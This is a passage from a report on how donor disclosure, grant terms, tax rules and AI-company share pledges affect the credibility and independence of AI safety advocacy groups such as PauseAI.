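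Naming the donors can remove some of this advantage. In an earlier experiment, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky varied how much participants learned about the interests behind an ad. According to Reuters' *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective*, they found that voters may discount a group's ad when they know more about who financed it. Ridout, Franz and Fowler reported in 2015 that disclosure made a group's attack ad about as effective as a candidate's. Disclosure did not favor groups with small donors over groups with large ones, which is discouraging for organizations that hope to win people over by listing small donations.

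The two teams then worked together on *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016). They recruited 2,020 people online and showed them an ad attacking Mike Erickson, an invented state senator. Several versions were sponsored by USA Forward, also invented, and differed only in the statement at the end. One statement named four top donors, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each. Another stated that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors." Other participants saw the usual legal statement, no statement, or an ad from Erickson's opponent.

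Every version of the attack ad hurt Erickson, and only 16 percent of participants said they would vote for him. He did somewhat better when the ad named its donors than when it included a statement that they were secret. But naming the donors was not clearly better for him than the usual statement or no statement, so the result only weakly supports the researchers' view that requiring ads to name their donors "may be an effective reform." Disclosing the secrecy did little to weaken the attack. The researchers thought viewers might have missed such a subtle cue. They also worried that the ad's reference to "special interests" had made all participants think about money.

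A group with rich donors therefore has an awkward incentive to hide them, because naming them may immediately lose it some support, while secrecy does little harm unless somebody exposes it. PauseAI UK's admission that some of its donors are anonymous may not hurt it much with people who hear about it in passing, but reporters and opponents will look more closely.

These groups would most like to know how much trust they save by naming a sponsor before a reporter does, but there seems to be no published experiment that measures this. Researchers would have to describe the same group to different people, with the group disclosing its sponsor in one version and a reporter exposing it in the other.

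There are also few experiments with foundations as sponsors. In a 2016 online experiment with 591 Americans, some participants read that a nonprofit, either the Gates Foundation or an education policy group, had written a state senator's bill on college funding. The nonprofits' involvement could make people view the bill more favorably, but less reliably when the story included a university president's objections, and AI safety groups nearly always face objections.

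### False and unproven accusations

People who believe a false accusation presumably react as if it were true, so Chow and Levin's results give some idea of how much harm an accusation does when people have good reason to believe it. Their participants were given the word of intelligence agencies, which real accusers seldom have. Politicians in Canada, the United States and Europe have repeatedly claimed that foreign powers were behind environmental protests, but Chow and Levin write that no conclusive evidence has emerged for any of these claims. In a real dispute, the public hears a charge from an opponent and a denial from the accused, as when OpenAI suggested that Elon Musk might be behind Encode. The experiments on sponsors do not show which side people believe.

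There also seems to be no experiment on the claim that protesters are paid, though many people believe it. YouGov's *Democrats are more likely than Republicans to describe recent protests as peaceful* reports an October 2025 survey of 1,086 Americans. One in five thought protesters in the United States were often paid, including 43 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats. Only 1 percent said anyone had ever paid them to protest. Abels (2025), in *Critics of ‘Hands Off’ protests mislead with photos, videos*, checked social media posts about supposedly paid protesters at that April's demonstrations against President Trump, and none of the claims held up.

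The survey can't show whether such claims made Republicans suspicious or whether Republicans accepted them because they already disliked the protests. If the suspicion extends to all kinds of protests, it is a particular problem for Humans First, which is trying to recruit conservatives.

Research on elections is the nearest substitute for the missing experiments. *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* describes a nationwide survey experiment after the 2018 midterms in which claims of fraud without evidence reduced people's confidence in elections, so an accusation can evidently do harm without proof. But those claims came from prominent politicians and were about something every voter knows, whereas most people have never heard of PauseAI or Encode. They have no loyalty to these groups that would make them doubt an accusation, but they are also less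 likely to hear one.

A useful experiment would describe an AI safety group in four ways: with no mention of its funding, with the group naming its main donor, with a reporter exposing the same donor, and with a false charge that the group denies. Researchers would need about 1,560 people for each description, or more than 6,000 in total, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in trust from 50 to 45 percent. They should also question participants again a few weeks later, because existing experiments mostly measured opinions right after people learned about the sponsor.

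Even then, the results might overstate the damage to an established group. When researchers invent a group, participants know only what they have just read about it, so they have no prior knowledge to weigh against news about its sponsor. In Kenilworth, by contrast, people could judge the protest by what they already knew of their neighbors.

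## The size and conditions of a gift

Experiments on trust measure how outsiders react to a sponsor. Two sociological studies of American movements directly examined whether a sponsor's money helped groups survive or changed what they did. One covered homeless people's groups that had almost no resources of their own, and the other covered abortion-rights groups that had begun to hire staff.

### Homeless groups and their benefactors

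For *Mobilization at the Margins*, Cress and Snow (1996) did fieldwork on 15 protest organizations of homeless people in eight cities. They sorted the groups' resources into moral support, such as public endorsements; material goods, such as money and meeting space; information, such as advice on strategy; and people, such as leaders. Using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that successful cases share, they found three combinations of resources among the groups that remained viable. Some kinds of resource contributed more than others, so a patron who gives only what is convenient may not give what the group needs.

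Support from outside organizations kept these groups viable without moderating their tactics. This is hard to reconcile with Piven and Cloward's view that elite support moderates poor people's protest. Homeless people are a good test of that view because they have little influence except through disruption.

The patrons' own beliefs may explain the result. *Brother Spared a Dime*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article about research by Snow and others on homeless protest, gives the example of Casa Maria, a Catholic Worker group whose motto is "Comfort the afflicted and afflict the comfortable." A patron like that has no reason to ask for quieter protests. Snow argues that wealthier cities are more likely to have organizations that can pass money to activists.

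Fifteen groups are too few to show how patrons usually behave, and a local charity that lends a group a meeting room has less power over it than a foundation that pays most of the group's salaries. *Elites' Influence on Global Progressive Change* (Rathjen, 2023), a review of research on foundations, cites Minkoff and Agnone's warning that it is too early to generalize from individual cases of co-optation. The same caution applies to cases in which patrons did no harm.

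### Paid staff in the abortion-rights movement

Staggenborg found in 1988 that paid staff made abortion-rights organizations more stable and their tactics more conventional, but the order of events matters for interpreting this finding. According to the publisher's description of her later book, *The Pro-Choice Movement*, a small group of activists built on the momentum of other 1960s movements to win legal abortion in the Supreme Court's 1973 decision *Roe v. Wade*. That victory then made it harder to mobilize supporters.

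*Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* cites Staggenborg's finding that the National Abortion Rights Action League (NARAL) then became more professional and formal, which helped it survive and made it easier to lobby and go to court. Attacks by opponents of abortion also strengthened the movement in these years, so it did not survive because of its staff alone. Local activists meanwhile protected clinics and escorted patients past protesters. The national office's conventional tactics evidently did not stop volunteers elsewhere from doing confrontational and sometimes dangerous work.

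Paid staff may still have made the movement less inventive. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) describes professionalization as something that helps movements survive but is associated with less innovation in tactics and strategy, with abortion rights as the typical case. Hiring staff may not cause the decline in innovation, since groups may hire once they have found tactics that work and would have experimented less anyway.

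Volunteers may also do less once a group has employees. Kleidman (1994) reviewed earlier studies and found three patterns in how professionals affect volunteers. In only one of them did professionals inhibit or erode volunteer activism. A patron who pays for a director should therefore check whether volunteers leave rather than assume they will.

### The public support test

American tax law discourages charities from depending on one donor. A 501(c)(3) is either a public charity or a private foundation, and private foundations face stricter rules, which Congress passed in 1969. Many public charities keep their status by showing that at least a third of their support over five years came from the public, from government or from other public charities. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the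 charity's total support, but they count in full toward that total.

Suppose a charity raises $1 million over five years from many small donors and also has one large donor.

| Large donor's gift | Total support | Part of the large gift that counts | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $3 million | $60,000 | $1.06 million (35.3%) |
| $5 million | $6 million | $120,000 | $1.12 million (18.7%) |

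The charity passes with the $2 million gift and fails with the $5 million gift, although its small donors gave the same amount in both cases. It could take at most about $2.19 million from the large donor and still pass. To accept more, it would have to find more small donors.

A charity whose public support is below a third but at least 10 percent can try a looser test. It must show that it continuously seeks support from the public or other public sources. The IRS also considers other facts, such as whether the charity's board broadly represents the public and whether its membership dues are low enough for a wide range of people. In an example on the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* page, a charity with 15 percent public support would have to describe such facts on its tax form. The charity with the $5 million donor is in a similar position.

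There are several exceptions:

- A new charity does not have to pass in its first five years, which is when a protest group is most likely to depend on one patron.
- The 2 percent limit does not apply to gifts from government or from other publicly supported charities.
- A charity can leave out an "unusual grant," a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor who was attracted by the charity's public support. Tax Notes' *Grant Is an 'Unusual Grant'* explains that the charity removes such a gift from both parts of the fraction. If the $5 million qualified, the charity's public support would be 100 percent.

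The IRS considers a donor's conditions when it decides whether a grant is unusual. The accounting firm EY (2025) lists material restrictions on the gift among the factors, along with whether the charity has a representative board and whether it will need more such grants to pay its bills.

The test measures how many donors a charity has, which is a poor guide to whether it is a grassroots group. If seventeen unrelated millionaires gave equal amounts and nobody else gave anything, the charity would have 34 percent public support, because 2 percent of the total would count from each. The test also does not apply to 501(c)(4) groups, so Public First Action and Build American AI could each take all their money from one donor.

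### General or restricted, one year or several

A general grant lets a group decide how to spend the money, while a restricted grant pays only for agreed purposes. The clearest evidence that restrictions can change a movement is the Ford Foundation's 1968 agreement with Cesar Chavez, which barred his service center from putting economic pressure on growers. General grants avoid such restrictions, but they don't stop a foundation from favoring moderate groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Fund Us Like You Want Us to Win’* (2020) reports that the W.K. Kellogg Foundation gave nine established organizations, including the NAACP and the Urban League, $144 million in unrestricted money over a decade, and gave $200,000 to a fund for newer Black-led movements.

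Some restrictions limit the donor's influence on politics more than they limit the group's independence. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that neither of its two $20 million gifts to Public First Action may be used to influence elections. If the group kept to those terms, all of the $24.3 million it had sent to its super PACs by the end of September must have come from other donors, whom it has not named.

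Generous grants without conditions can attract people who care more about the money than the cause. This worried effective altruists in 2022, when their movement suddenly had a great deal to spend, according to a post copied by Longterm Wiki. One writer had heard of online chat groups for gaming the grant selection process, and mentioned an unconditional $50,000 scholarship. A patron can reduce this risk without dictating tactics by giving general grants only to groups that already have unpaid members.

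The length of a grant matters because a group that needs renewal every year has a reason to please its patron even if the grant has no conditions. In 2015 the Ford Foundation gave $1,344,338 to the Black-Led Movement Fund, which pooled money from several foundations for protest groups. Ford also promised long-term support to the Movement for Black Lives, but it never gave to the fund again. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the reported reason was that the movement's platform called Israel an "apartheid state." Ford said it had instead given millions directly to groups in the movement. Whatever Ford's motive, any group that heard the reported reason learned that it could lose a grant for work on policing because of a statement on foreign policy.

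Several foundations made long-term pledges after the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The California Endowment pledged $225 million over ten years, and the Packard Foundation pledged $100 million over five. A long pledge protects a group that displeases its funder only if the funder can't withdraw the money. Even then the money can run out, as the Garland Fund's did. The funder may also have to keep paying a group that has stopped doing useful work.

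Spreading a gift over several years also reduces the foundation's share of the budget. If Clear River raises $40,000 a year on its own and receives the full $200,000 in one year, the foundation supplies 83 percent of that year's income. If the foundation instead pays $40,000 a year for five years, it supplies half. Clear River could then afford a part-time organizer but probably not a director and an office, so it would have less to lose when the grant ended.

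### Caps on one donor's share, and matching

A group can also cap the share of its funding that comes from any one donor, as the 1969 tax law did for voter registration groups. Under the same 25 percent cap, Clear River could accept only $13,333 a year from the foundation until it raised more elsewhere. Caps are therefore hardest on groups with little money of their own, which also most need protection from a patron.

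A group that can't afford a strict cap could put part of a large gift in reserve. PauseAI appears to have received more than half its money from one institute. If it kept a year's salaries in the bank, its leaders could refuse an unwelcome request without laying off staff the next month. The donor would have to accept that some of the money would sit unused.

In a matching grant, the patron adds a fixed amount to every dollar that other people give. This ties the patron's gift to the group's success in attracting small donors, and the ratio determines how dependent the group becomes on the patron. If small donors gave a charity $1 million and one patron matched it two for one, the charity would have 35.3 percent public support and pass the tax test. With a three-for-one match, public support would be 27 percent, and the charity would have to rely on the looser test.

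The case for matching rests more on this arithmetic than on evidence about movements. A match adds nothing if the patron would have given the full amount anyway, and it may encourage a group to write alarming appeals because they bring in small gifts quickly. Small donations are also weaker evidence of commitment than volunteers' time. A patron who wanted to encourage participation could instead promise to pay for another organizer once a group had, say, 50 volunteers who came every month.

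### Pay for organizers, and anonymity

Paying organizers is easier to defend than paying people to attend. An organizer's wage supports work that a group needs between protests, and outsiders can still judge the protest by how many unpaid people come. If a patron pays half the crowd, its size no longer shows how many people care. The payments also discredit the unpaid half, because a reporter who learns of them can't tell who was paid. Bus fares are less of a problem, since a free ride is worth little to someone who doesn't want to go, but a group should say who paid for them.

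A patron should also avoid judging an organizer by news coverage, a measure that rewarded Just Stop Oil even for hostile articles. *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink* (2023), an opinion piece by Ben Naimark-Rowse in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, recommends looking at whether a group recruits and keeps volunteers, develops leaders and builds coalitions. Naimark-Rowse is a researcher who wants foundations to support more protest. These measures would show whether paid staff were driving volunteers away, and they are easier to attribute to a grant than a new law is.

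Naimark-Rowse also points out that many foundations fund only registered organizations, which excludes informal groups. A registered group can hold the money for an informal one, but then it too has some power over the informal group.

Some donors, including some of PauseAI UK's, want to stay anonymous. American tax forms offer a compromise that charities already use. A charity lists the amount of every unusual grant, but not the donor's name, on a public form. An established charity that relies on the public support test also reports its percentage of public support, so anyone can see whether it depends on a few large donors without knowing who they are. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to calculate this percentage, but it could choose to.

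### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 created many donors whose wealth depends on the company that AI safety groups want to restrain. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the main sources of money, partly using TechCrunch estimates. The values below come from different days, so they use different share prices.

| Source | Approximate value | Limits |
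|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, owned by the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at $95 a share | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, one for newer employees |
| Founders' pledges of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding, and shares locked for up to a year |

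The company's fund won't be a direct source of campaign money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Some employees have also pledged shares specifically to 501(c)(3) charities, which excludes 501(c)(4) groups. But protest groups need very little money. Just 0.01 percent of the employees' pledged shares would be $2.3 million, more than twice what PauseAI's leaders would like to spend in a year.

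Employees have a conflict of interest, because a successful campaign for a pause would probably lower the value of their shares. Promising to give the shares away does not remove the conflict. Suppose an employee owns $10 million in shares, pledges half to charity and qualifies for the three-for-one match. If a pause cut the share price by 30 percent, she would lose $1.5 million of her own money, and her charities would lose $6 million. She might oppose a pause so that her charities could buy more malaria nets. A group that keeps donated shares has the same problem, since its success would reduce its assets.

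Shareholders could also profit from some regulation. Strict safety tests would protect Anthropic's position if it could afford them and a new company could not. A donor might sincerely want those tests and still benefit from them, so opponents could easily attribute the gift to self-interest. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes an online commenter who warned that critics could portray groups that accept such money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders."

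The same article, from a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, predicts that PauseAI will get little of the money and that organizations doing safety work useful to Anthropic will get more. That would be channeling through selection, and it could happen without any donor attaching a condition. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that employees don't have to agree on everything for this to happen. They share a financial interest, a social circle, information sources and often the same advisers, so their gifts may favor similar groups. The post concedes that some employees may fund work like PauseAI's, just as employees of drug companies give to critics of the industry. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also signed the July letter on pacing AI development, although signing a letter is a smaller commitment than funding a group that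 wants to stop their employer.

The public support test would not detect this kind of dependence. It combines a donor's gifts with those of close relatives and companies the donor controls, but not with those of colleagues. A charity could therefore pass with all of its income coming in equal parts from seventeen Anthropic employees. Giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, could make the connection even harder to see. The sponsoring charity is often publicly supported, so its grants may be exempt from the 2 percent limit.

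Pooling donations under an independent committee can separate individual donors from decisions about grants, but the money may still come from only a few sources. Borealis Philanthropy, which ran the Black-Led Movement Fund, had given away more than $62 million by 2020, and over three-quarters of that money came from five foundations. A pool funded by Anthropic employees would still shrink if the company's share price fell, and its committee would know which donors could replenish it.

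A group can reduce these conflicts by setting its own terms:

- It can ask donors to sell their shares first, or sell donated shares at once, so that its budget doesn't rise and fall with the company's value.
- It can ask for several years' money in advance, with no right to withdraw it and no say over strategy.
- It can cap the combined share of its income from one company's employees, founders and investors, and publish that figure without naming individuals.
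- It can refuse donors whose work it has to judge. METR, which evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk.

Even organizations that comment on AI companies professionally have widely different policies on accepting money from those companies and their employees. Transformer asked about these policies in March 2026. At the time, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepted money from large AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepted no money from companies that develop the most advanced AI or from their employees. CAIS, which incubated Humans First, had no published policy on donations from those employees.

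Anthropic's match complicates any rule that distinguishes employees from their employer. If a long-serving employee pledges $10,000 in shares and the company adds $30,000, three-quarters of the money comes from Anthropic. Humans in Control's rule, which allows gifts from employees but not from top executives, doesn't determine whether the group should accept the company's $30,000. Groups have a little time to decide, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).
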